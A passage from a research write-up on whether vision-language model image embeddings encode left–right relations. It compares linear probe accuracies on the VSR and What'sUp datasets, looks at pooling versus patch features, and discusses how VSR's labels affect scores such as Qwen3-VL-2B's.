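Mostajabdaveh and Zhou repeated their classifier test on VSR's left and right captions. From the whole image vector, the classifiers scored between 47.5% and 52.7%, compared with 65.0% to 93.7% on What'sUp. A text-only program scored 50.1%. Limiting the test to the 56 most frequent object combinations gave 48.1% to 54.2%, so the greater variety of objects did not explain the low scores. The test still gave 72.3% to 75.4% when it used the patches of those photographs, so pooling had apparently lost the relation, as with the rotated composites. The finding that image vectors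 contain left and right therefore holds for the clean photographs in What'sUp but not for the cluttered ones in VSR.

VSR's looser labels can't explain this result. Of its true captions, 89% hold from the viewer's side, so a model that always judged left and right correctly from that side would still agree with them. The labels matter more for the four-option scores, where Qwen3-VL-2B reached 90.7% on Subset B after its repair and 43.9% on VSR. Ordinary photographs often show more than one relation, so a test that accepts only one answer will count some correct answers as errors.
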